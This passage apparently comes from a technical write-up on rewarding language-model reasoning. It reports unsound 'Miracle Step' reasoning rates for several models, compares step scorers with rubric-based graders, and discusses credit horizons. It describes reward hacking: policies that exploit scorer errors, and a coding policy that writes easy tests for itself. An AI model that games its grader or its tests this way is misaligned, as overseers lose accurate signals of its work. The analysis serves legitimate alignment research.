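Larger models also had the problem. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning, the annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way and the models date from 2025, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

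The step scorer that Mang and colleagues tested was poor at catching these faults, with an F1 of 0.38. A model that graded each solution against criteria written for that problem reached 0.69. They then trained a second policy on this model's grades instead of on outcomes. By an automatic count, its Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. The annotators found a smaller improvement overall. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but 153 of 457 correct solutions (33%) were still unsound.

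This is good evidence for rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer, but weaker evidence for scoring unfinished text, because the grading model read each solution once, after it was complete. The criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for every problem also helped the grading model a great deal.

### A different horizon for each reward

A developer can use different horizons for different scorers. Every step can safely get credit for an outcome checked against an answer key, because early steps can't sway the key, and this outcome credit also guards against empty answers. If a learned scorer reads earlier text, that text can sway it, so each step should get credit only for its own score from that scorer. Delta's update already combines the two this way.

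Giving full credit for the outcome stops being safe when the policy can influence how the outcome is checked, as it could in the coding task by writing its own tests. Full credit then rewards the plan of writing easy tests first again, so the developer has to shorten the horizon for the outcome reward too and rely on approval.

Even with a reliable answer key, credit depends on how step scores and correctness are weighted. With Gao and colleagues' weights of 1 for step scores and 5 for correctness, a Miracle Step that scores 0 in a correct answer gets a credit of 5, while a sound step that scores 0.9 in an answer that later goes wrong gets 0.9. Step scores would need a much larger weight to discourage Miracle Steps, but a larger weight would also increase what the policy gains by exploiting the scorer's errors.
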